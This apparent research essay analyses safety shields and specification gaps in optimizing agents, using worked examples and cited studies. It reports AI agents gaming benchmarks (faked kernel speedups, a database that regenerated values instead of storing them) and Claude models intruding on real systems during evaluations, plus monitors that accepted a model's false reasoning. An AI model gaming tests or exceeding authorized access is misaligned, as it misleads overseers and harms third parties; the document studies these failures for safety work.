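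A permitted plan can also be similar in value to the forbidden one without causing the same harm. The motorway is worth nearly as much as the shortcut, and it keeps the van away from the children. From maximization alone, we can infer that the agent will recover as much of the lost score as it can, but not whether the harm will return too.

Arbital's precondition about the agent's search comes closer to supporting the argument, because it ensures that the new plan shares the consequence the agent is rewarded for. For the harm to return too, it must come from that same consequence. In the happiness story, the AI pursues the same drugged brain state that the programmers object to. Similarly, the car's speed produces both the reward and the danger. But the van is rewarded for reaching its destination, and crossing the playground is only one way to get there.

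Blocking should therefore work much better against harmful side effects than against harm that is built into the goal. In Remedy Rush the harm is a side effect, because the reward is for health items and the harmful items are merely in the way. On its easiest level, an agent trained without a limit earned a reward of 50.78 at a cost of 52.44, while the most reliable constrained method earned 38.19 at a cost of 4.90. The constraint removed more than 90% of the cost and only about a quarter of the reward. However, Tomilin and colleagues designed their tasks so that agents could always avoid the costs, which may not be possible in real problems.

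### Shields that return the closest safe action

In some shields, engineers build nearness in. A shield that replaces unsafe actions needs some way to choose the replacement, and a common answer is the safe action closest to the one the agent wanted. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, write this as an optimization problem:

choose the action a in K that minimizes ‖a − π(s)‖²

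Here π(s) is the action the agent proposes in state s, and K is the set of permitted actions. The shield replaces π(s) with the action in K that has the smallest squared distance from it. If the agent proposes driving the car at 80, the shield substitutes 50, the nearest permitted speed.

The same method sends the van down the path beside the playground. The motorway would earn more reward, but the shield chooses by the distance between actions, not by reward. If that path is also dangerous and the engineers forgot to forbid it, the shield will have replaced a blocked plan with a dangerous one that the specification misses, without any optimization by the agent. A van that is still learning might discover that asking for the motorway earns 9.5 and asking for the shortcut only 7, and change its request. One that has finished learning would keep asking for the shortcut.

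Massiani and colleagues also show how accurate the permitted set K has to be. They define the *critical set* as the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the agent's proposal as the best safe action is. They prove that the shield always makes the right correction if and only if K includes the best safe action and excludes the whole critical set. Mistakes about other actions don't matter, because the shield would never select them.

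They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with a simple controller and learned the permitted set by trial and error. After 20 short runs, four of which ended in failure, the learned set was still missing 43% of the safe combinations of state and action. Even so, the corrected actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the available range on average, and by 10% at most.

They use distance for simplicity and note that other measures can take its place. With reward, the critical set is all the harmful plans that score at least as high as the best harmless one. The car's best harmless speed is 30, so its critical set is every speed above 30, and the rule fails because it doesn't cover speeds between 30 and 50. For the van, only the shortcut is in the critical set. The engineers could leave the path out of the rule, however dangerous it was, and the van would still take the motorway.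 But if roadworks closed the motorway and no other harmless route scored as much as 7, the path would join the critical set and the omission would matter.

The critical set also depends on the agent. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the simple controller with one that proposed actions at random, every unsafe action became critical, and the shield had to learn almost the entire boundary between safe and unsafe. So a permitted set that is accurate enough for one controller may be far too inaccurate for another.

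## Why stronger search finds the specification's mistakes

An optimizer carries out only one of the plans it considers, so a safety specification can be right about nearly all plans and still be wrong about the one the optimizer chooses.

### A thousand plans

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, of which 100 are harmful. The shield permits all 900 harmless plans and blocks 98 of the harmful ones. It misses the other 2, a miss rate of 2%, so the agent can choose from 902 plans. The shield has classified 998 of the 1,000 plans correctly.

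Suppose also that the two misses score higher than every harmless plan. The agent draws n permitted plans at random, possibly drawing the same plan more than once, and carries out the one with the highest score. It does harm if it draws either miss even once, so the chance of harm is:

P = 1 − (1 − 2/902)ⁿ

With the same shield in every case, this is about 0.2% for n = 1, 20% for n = 100 and 89% for n = 1,000. An agent that compared all 902 plans would be certain to choose a miss.

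Improving the rule reduces the risk, but a larger search can cancel the gain. If the engineers halve the miss rate, 1 of 901 permitted plans is harmful, and the chance of harm at n = 1,000 falls from 89% to 67%. It returns to 89% if the agent searches 2,000 plans. To keep the chance below 5% at n = 1,000, the engineers would have to reduce the harmful share of permitted plans to about 1 in 20,000. If the overall proportion of harmful plans stayed the same, their shield could miss only about 1 harmful plan in 2,200, compared with 1 in 50 originally.

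The same arithmetic applies to random testing. Engineers who check 100 permitted plans at random have an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though an agent that searches 1,000 plans will probably do harm. They would learn more by checking the highest-scoring permitted plans.

All this depends on the misses outscoring every other plan. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is harmful, the best of n plans is no more likely to be harmful than any other, and the chance of harm stays near 0.2% however long the agent searches. If the misses score below every harmless plan, the agent does harm only when every plan it draws is a miss. With two draws, the chance of that is about 1 in 200,000, so search makes this agent safer.

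### Averages and extremes

Many real cases fall in between, with some misses scoring well and others badly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a similar situation, in which a language model produces n answers to a question with a checkable solution and a reward model (a program trained to score answers) picks the one with the highest score. The choice is correct if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

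When n is small, the outcome depends mostly on which kind of answer scores better on average. When n is large, it depends on which kind produces more extreme scores. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, and incorrect answers have a lower average but a wider spread. More search then helps at first and hurts later. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

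Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations of those scores. The estimate ignores how common each kind of answer is, so it is far too low when one kind is rare, as misses are when the shield is good.

To see how much rarity matters, suppose harmless plans have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while misses have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent draws from a very large pool in which misses are again 2 in every 902 permitted plans. The middle column below gives the chance of harm in this case, and the columns on either side give it for the two simpler cases.

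| Plans drawn | Misses outscore everything | Misses score lower on average but vary more | Score unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 55% | 0.2% |

In the middle case, the risk falls to about 0.15% at two draws, then rises. An engineer who watched only weak agents could easily conclude that more search was safe.

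Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. In some settings accuracy kept improving as n grew, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. In others it levelled off or fell, so stronger selection sometimes lowers accuracy. These figures can't be used to estimate how often misses outscore harmless plans behind a shield, because a reward model is supposed to track correctness, whereas an agent's reward may have nothing to do with safety.

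### When harmful plans score well

Safety rules usually make the agent slow down, use more energy or take a longer route. A harmful plan that the rule fails to block avoids these burdens, which gives it an advantage over harmless plans that follow the rule. The agent that keeps its hot-water tank nearly empty to save energy is an example. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents that receive vague instructions, where the easiest plan that satisfies the wording is one the user would have rejected.

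If a rule is a binding constraint, at least one forbidden plan scores better than anything the rule permits, but the abuses the rule misses may not score better than the acceptable plans. Engineers may well think of the highest-scoring abuses first, in which case the ones they forget will tend to score lower.

Searches for faster code provide clear examples of misses that outscore honest work. Several benchmarks ask AI agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and reward them for speed. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common kind calculated with less numerical precision than the task required, which skipped work that the rules were meant to require. Others altered the function that measured the running time.

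Such exploits can score far higher than legitimate solutions. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that some early runs showed speedups of more than 1,000 times because the agent exploited how the testing program reused its inputs. A search that keeps the kernel with the highest measured speedup would choose one of these exploits over any legitimate result, even if the exploits were rare.

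A good specification can leave very few exploits. In a related benchmark, better checks removed most of them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 kernels that still beat the standard version after stricter tests. Two AI judges agreed in flagging only six, and four of those were real exploits. All four relied on the benchmark's fixed settings, such as its input sizes, which the new tests were not designed to cover.

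Harmful plans should score badly when the harm also ruins the task. A delivery van that crashes doesn't deliver its parcels, so a better planner will avoid crashes even if the shield permits them. For many accidents, then, stronger search also improves safety.

Both patterns can occur with a single faulty check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments in which training rewarded any answer an imperfect verifier accepted. From one starting point, the acceptance rate rose while correctness fell throughout. From another, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout, even though some exploits were present from the beginning.

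### When honest success is rare

Misses can also come to dominate because harmless plans stop working. Let α be the fraction of a model's answers that are correct, and ε the fraction of its incorrect answers that a verifier wrongly accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is:

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

With ε at 2%, this share is about 2% when half the answers are correct, but 66% when only 1 in 100 is. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there are fewer correct answers for it to accept.

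*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this trend in solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where the model needed two attempts to get both a pass and a fail, 28% of the passes were wrong. The figure was 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges found fewer mistakes but the same upward trend. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search, because part of the rise may come from harder problems also being harder to verify.

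The same reasoning applies to a strict shield on a difficult task. Suppose that only 9 of the 900 harmless plans in the first example complete the task, but both harmful plans that the shield misses also complete it. Then 2 of the 11 successful plans are harmful, so an agent that picks a successful plan at random will do harm about 18% of the time, even if the harmful plans score no higher than the others.

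### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed a related effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision-maker estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

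When all the options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is about 0.85 with 3 options and about 2 with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the average disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 98%.

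The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, not making a bad decision. The choice may still be the best one available on the evidence. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about how good such options usually are, which lowers the highest estimates.

That remedy doesn't help with a shield's misses. The agent may know exactly how much reward a missed plan will bring and get all of it. The error is in the line between permitted and forbidden plans, so correcting the agent's reward estimates leaves the missed plan just as attractive.

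Yudkowsky connects the two problems in *Goodhart's Curse*. The name also refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an AI maximizes a score U that its designers intended to match their true values V, it will tend to find places where U is higher than V. In his example, five of ten actions are worth $10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that trusts the estimates will choose one of the bad five about 90% of the time.

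He expects the problem to grow with the number of plans an AI searches, even if it gradually improves one plan instead of comparing a list of them. But he admits that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions, and he gives a counterexample in which a measure and a goal are positively correlated and both follow bell curves. In that case, choosing the plan that scores highest on the measure is the best way to get a high value of the goal.

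Later theorems specify some of these conditions. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study plans whose measured score is the true goal plus an error. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 4 and 1. Among plans with very high measured scores, about 80% of the score then comes from the true goal. Harder optimization still produces more of the goal, so they call this case benign.

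The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are independent of the goal, plans selected for extremely high scores are on average no better than unselected plans, because nearly all of their score is error. If the largest errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, the outcome can be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which pushing the score ever higher drives the goal to its minimum.

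The kernel's 1,000-fold speedup is one of these extreme errors. It came entirely from the flaw in the test, and no realistic improvement to kernels that didn't exploit the flaw would have matched it.

### Mistakes in a constraint

Errors in a constraint are also asymmetric. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) considers problems where the true limit is h(x) ≤ 0, but the optimizer has only an approximation, ĥ(x) ≤ 0. Where the approximation is too strict, the optimizer may reject an acceptable plan and lose some performance, but where it is too lenient, the optimizer may choose a plan that breaks the true limit.

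A rule that wrongly blocks one plan gives no protection against another that it wrongly permits. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a rule's safety, which depends on whether the rule blocks the agent's whole critical set.

*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) describes a test in which an optimizer used a single approximation of an unknown constraint, fitted to all the available data. Because the data were uneven, the optimizer returned a plan that badly violated the real constraint. The paper's proposed method relearned the constraint at each step and searched only near existing data. It found a plan with almost no violation, although it had less data.

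An optimizer doesn't always exploit an inaccurate constraint. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. Errors in the planner's estimates of its distance from these limits, including random noise, made it too cautious. One possible reason is that a path has to pass the check at every step, so random errors block more good paths than they let bad ones through. But an error in the planner's model of its own speed led to repeated violations.

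This suggests that random noise is less dangerous than a systematic omission. A noisy rule might wrongly permit a harmful step once and block it the next time. If a rule omits a requirement, it permits every plan that violates that requirement, so the agent can choose the plan with the highest reward and rely on it being permitted.

### What happens to things the objective omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this isn't obviously true. Extreme values are likely if the optimizer pushes the variables in its objective to unusual levels, but they might not be if those variables only need to reach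 ordinary levels.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when omitting attributes from an objective leads to disaster. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to maximize that objective.

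Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would improve its score, so the robot could not have finished optimizing.

The robot uses up the omitted attributes because they compete for resources with the attributes it is maximizing, not because it has a preference against them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since some attributes may matter little or have a tolerable minimum.

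**Theorem 2** gives a necessary and sufficient condition for *every* incomplete objective to be capable of making the person's utility arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every value of u, the set of possible states in which the person's utility is at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world changes too far in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any level we name, or below it, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

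Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

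For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The robot may pass near this state, but it won't stop there. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. This is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic, because the zero minimum limits the loss. Theorem 2 predicts unlimited losses only when an attribute can fall without limit.

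The model also assumes that everything people care about uses up the same limited resources, which is often false. A van's passengers may want a smooth ride, and smooth driving may also save fuel. Optimizing for fuel alone would then improve the ride too.

### Omissions from a shield's specification

A shield can set a floor to protect an attribute that the objective omits. In the model, this raises the attribute's minimum, b_k. Theorem 1 still holds, so the robot will still push the attribute as low as the floor allows. Engineers should therefore set the floor at a level they would accept permanently, because the attribute will probably stay there.

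Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a strict version of this idea, in which the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly at its starting value. If the objective correctly represents the person's preferences about the remaining attributes, anything that raises the robot's score also benefits the person. In the recommendation example, a shield that keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 6 would limit revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, but the total would still rise from 18 to 19.5.

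Now suppose the engineers forget about well-being and protect only diversity. These are the final states under each specification:

| Attributes the shield protects | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity only | 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Diversity and well-being | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

The partial shield prevents more than half of the loss, but the total still ends below its starting value. Well-being falls to zero, just as it would without a shield. If well-being could fall much lower and lowering it further freed more resources, the partial shield would not prevent a disaster, because Theorem 2 requires only one unprotected attribute that can fall far enough.

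But omitting an attribute from a constraint can be harmless if the objective covers it. If the recommendation system maximized the sum of all four attributes, it would settle at 5 for each, and leaving well-being out of the shield would do no damage. An omission causes this kind of harm only if the objective also leaves out the attribute or gives it too little weight. Engineers who write the objective and the specification separately therefore have two chances to include each attribute, although they may overlook the same ones both times.

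Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting a person revise the objective as the world changes. They are cautious about the alternative of keeping everything else unchanged, because the set of omitted attributes is presumably large and unknown. A shield's engineers face the same difficulty when deciding where to set floors.

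## When the shield's model of the world is wrong

A shield's guarantee no longer applies once an effect occurs that the shield's environment model omits. An agent that learns in the real world may produce such an effect by accident. If the effect raises its reward, the agent will learn to produce it again.

### How an agent learns to use an omitted effect

Suppose the water pressure in the hot-water tank example rises every night, pushing the inflow to 3 litres per second when the shield's model allows for only 2. Suppose also that the heater uses the least energy when the tank is full, and that the agent's reward measures only the energy it saves, because the engineers left safety to the shield.

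The agent is still experimenting, and one night it opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres and nobody is drawing water. The shield permits this, but the tank overflows, spilling 2 litres onto the floor. The heater now has a full tank and runs efficiently, so the agent receives a reward of 8.

A simple learning rule then updates Q, the agent's estimate of what opening the valve in this situation is worth:

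Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. If α is ½ and Q starts at 0, the estimate rises to 4 after the first spill, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. If keeping the valve shut is worth 5, the agent prefers to open it after the second spill. A fuller learning rule also credits the actions that led up to a reward, so the agent may learn to hold the tank at 93 litres until the pressure rises.

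The agent never tries to evade the shield and needs no information about the shield or the spill. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about AI agents that write software, which can exploit an omission without deception or intent to escape evaluation.

Learning does not always make a model gap worse. If the spilled hot water wasted enough energy to cut the reward to 3, the agent would learn to keep the valve shut at night, and the gap would do little damage. An agent trained in a simulator built from the shield's own model could not learn to wait for high pressure, because the simulated inflow would never exceed 2 litres per second. It might still cause a spill once it controlled a real tank.

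### Errors about limits and errors about motion

A safety check can be wrong about where the limit is, or about where an action will lead. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* tested these errors separately in a planning experiment. The planner had to steer a point past an obstacle to its goal. It sampled 1,200 sequences of eight moves, filtered out those it predicted would break a constraint, and concentrated its next samples around the best 24. After ten rounds, it carried out four moves and planned again.

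The researchers ran the planner with accurate information, then introduced one error at a time. In these results, a negative margin means that the point entered the obstacle or left the workspace:

| Planner's information | Closest distance to goal | Smallest margin at obstacle | Smallest margin at workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Exact margins and motion | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
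| Margins learned from the whole workspace | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Margins learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact margins plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact margins, wrong speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

With poor estimates of the margins, the overcautious planner stopped more than 3 units short of the goal. When it had exact information about the obstacle and the workspace but a speed error of 80% in its internal model of motion, it reached the goal. It planned a path that curved safely around the obstacle, but the path it followed broke constraints in three of five runs. The planner's own check had passed every plan, so the planner had no signal to slow down.

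The experiment had only five runs per condition, and three violations in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even if the speed error made no difference, all three violations would fall in the group with the error, and none in the group with exact information, about 1 time in 12. The experiment also tested only one size of speed error.

The result for margins may not generalize either. The random noise was equally likely to make a position look safer or more dangerous than it was, and the network trained on half the workspace happened to err towards caution. An estimate that consistently placed the obstacle too far away would presumably cause collisions, but the researchers didn't test one.

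The speed error is the closer parallel to a shield's model gap, because a shield computes its winning region from a model of how the world moves. Another test in the same paper used a body with momentum, which at full braking needs s²/2.4 units of distance to stop from speed s. With an obstacle 1.6 units ahead, the body avoided it from a speed of 1.4, where stopping takes 0.82 units, but hit it from a speed of 2.0, where stopping takes 1.67 units. A shield that took the speed to be 1.4 when it was 2.0 would therefore calculate that the body could still stop in time.

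### Can anyone certify that the model is complete?

Krentsel and colleagues set out the problem in terms of software development. A developer or an AI agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the stated requirements, which are meant to capture I, what the people responsible actually want. M is the model of the environment, which is meant to describe W, the real world. The requirement gap (for a shield, the specification gap) is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

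They also describe an *evaluation gap*, which arises when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks R in a situation that M includes, usually because the tests missed that situation. A sound proof can close this gap completely. A shield's theorem does this for the agent and shield combined, but it doesn't cover the other two gaps.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Those people cannot list their verdicts on every possible case. They often recognize bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, and they discover some of their preferences only when a case arises. For example, a company may realize that it wants a human to approve large refunds only after an AI agent pays its first four-figure one. Even a complete list of cases would need a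 complete description of the world, which would require closing the model gap too.

A program that predicted people's verdicts would not solve the problem. One trained on past verdicts could match all of them and still be wrong about new cases, and engineers writing one by hand would in effect have to build a simulated human.

For the model gap, Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can find out what a model omits by reasoning inside it. Engineers can add detail, but the larger model has the same problem. They can test in the real world instead, but the relevant conditions are often too numerous, expensive or dangerous to try. The world also changes after testing, sometimes because of the system they deployed.

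They make an exception for problems with explicit bounds, such as an 8-bit adder, which takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, the rules of Boolean logic determine what the circuit does with each, and the requirement is a single formula. Both gaps can be certified closed, but only for this property. A physical chip may also run too slowly or fail when it overheats, and each would need its own requirements and additions to the model.

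This argument is convincing about certification, but it does not show that every model omits something dangerous. A tank's model may include everything that matters even if nobody can prove it. Building an adequate model is also easier than one might conclude from this argument, because the model may include things that never happen. If the engineers allowed for an inflow of up to 10 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 69 litres. The night-time pressure would then be harmless, but the household would lose much of the tank's capacity. Alternatively, the engineers could make the model's assumption true by fitting a valve that physically limits the inflow to 2 litres per second, though they would still have to trust that valve.

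### The database that did not store its data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe an optimizer that exploited an incomplete model. In their system, Jitskit, AI coding agents write a *key-value store*, a simple database that keeps each value under a key and returns it on request. The agents start from scratch and repeatedly revise the store to make it faster. Instead of a runtime shield, Jitskit has a set of tests that every version must pass, and the inputs to those tests act as its model of the world.

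In an early run on YCSB, a standard speed benchmark, about 12 rounds of revision brought no progress. Then the number of operations per second jumped about sixfold. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random-number generator where it was supposed to read stored values.

YCSB calculates each value from the key and a small starting number called a seed, rather than using real data. The agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the tests read it. The results matched what the tests had written, so the program passed, but it had not stored any of the values and would have lost any real records a customer tried to store. In the paper's usual workload of 250 million values of 100 bytes each, the values take up 25 gigabytes, while 16-byte seeds for them would take up 4 gigabytes. The whole workload could therefore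 fit in fast memory.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute this case to both gaps. They admit they hadn't thought to require that the store preserve whatever data a client supplies, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The model gap seems to have mattered more, because Jitskit's correctness check already required each read to return the last value written. The agent's program would have failed that check as soon as somebody wrote a value that the generator couldn't reproduce.

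Liu and colleagues mostly recommend a better model. They advise using values that contain randomness hidden from the agent, along with tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure. The trick appeared again in a comparison where they ran the coding agent Claude Code without Jitskit's additional checks. On data from a photo service, the agent stored only the beginning of each value and recalculated the rest.

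Whether a shortcut counts as cheating can depend on the conditions the program will run in. In data from Meta, the keys were consecutive whole numbers, so an agent used each key directly as a storage position and skipped the usual step of scrambling it. With other kinds of keys, records would have collided and the store would have silently returned wrong data. Liu and colleagues blocked the shortcut with a test that shuffled the keys, and the version without it was 17% slower. But they point out that if the real keys will always be consecutive, engineers should say so in the specification, which makes the shortcut a legitimate optimization.

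Jitskit now includes an AI auditor that looks for such tricks and adds tests against them. The resulting stores beat the best existing system on all 18 configurations tried, by up to 4.6 times, so most of the search went into real improvements. The finished designs still had flaws that the tests were too limited to expose. Each speed test lasted 30 seconds, and none of the designs could reclaim space from old data. Several would shut down once their fixed storage filled up, and one would overwrite old records without warning.

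### Evaluations that were not isolated

In 2026, AI developers discovered that some of their safety tests had relied on a false model of the world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner company that had built the exercises.

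A review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. The company acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The safety case for the test relied on isolation, much as the tank's model relied on the inflow limit.

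Anthropic initially viewed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and environment around the AI. McKerchar, writing from the security industry in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, similarly treats them mainly as a failure of containment.

In September, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also reports a fourth incident. The company still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four. But it now also blames the models' biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and their reckless pursuit of the task despite possible harm.

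The evidence comes partly from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered information. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence that it wasn't did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When given more clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own after realizing its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

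A separate case also counts against a purely operational explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the cause could not have been testers wrongly believing it was offline.

As in the tank example, an action the designers considered safe became harmful in these incidents because one of their assumptions was false. The incidents differ from the tank example because nobody has shown that training rewarded the models for intruding on real systems. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not increase during training.

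The false assumption could also have misled a safety monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors accepted that description. A second check adds little protection if it relies on the description of the world given by the system it is checking. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

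### What cheaper proofs would fix

Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI is changing this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries. The proofs show that, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for inputs under 64 megabytes.

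This is a large advance on ordinary testing, which can try only some of the possible inputs, and it closes the evaluation gap for the stated property. The proofs also narrow the model gap, because they cover the compiled code that a computer runs and so don't depend on a correct translation from the source code that programmers write.

But a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, which is a specification gap. The proofs also do not cover larger inputs, uses of a library that the test programs leave out, or hardware that behaves differently from the model.

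If proofs were easier to produce, they would help with some of the key-value store's problems. One of Jitskit's designs discarded data in a situation labeled extremely rare in its own code. Tests had missed this, and Liu and colleagues think some form of verification is probably necessary to catch such failures. Trying to prove that the store returns every possible value correctly would also have exposed the recalculation trick, but a proof covering only the values YCSB generates would have certified the trick as correct.

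If proofs were easier to produce, engineers could also use more detailed models, such as one in which the tank's water pressure varies with the time of day, but someone would first have to notice that variation. In the cybersecurity tests, a proof that assumed the machines were isolated would have remained valid even while they were online. Anthropic suggests the more practical approach of checking every possible route to the internet before an evaluation begins and monitoring the logs while it runs.

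## Recorded cases of one loophole replacing another

A single exploit shows only that a specification had a gap. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument also predicts *substitution*, in which the optimizer moves to another undesired plan after someone closes the gap. Testing this requires a record of what happened after the fix, which many accounts of specification gaming lack.

### Eurisko and the war game

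Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko, a program that developed new designs and new rules of thumb by trial and error. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the rules filled more than 100 pages, a fleet could have up to 100 ships, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. Eurisko altered fleets, simulated battles between them, and learned from the winners.

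Most of the other entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that a fleet like this was the best possible. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons.

One of Eurisko's tactics was to use warships as fuel tenders. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle, in ships that served as tenders. When one of Eurisko's front-line ships was moderately damaged, it traded places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate.

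The tournament directors made swaps slower from 1982. Lenat reports that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility.

Swapping a damaged ship and sinking it are very different actions, but both stop it from holding back the rest. This fits the version of the argument in which the new plan shares a consequence with the old one. But Lenat doesn't say which rule change opened the second loophole, so it may have had nothing to do with the slower swaps.

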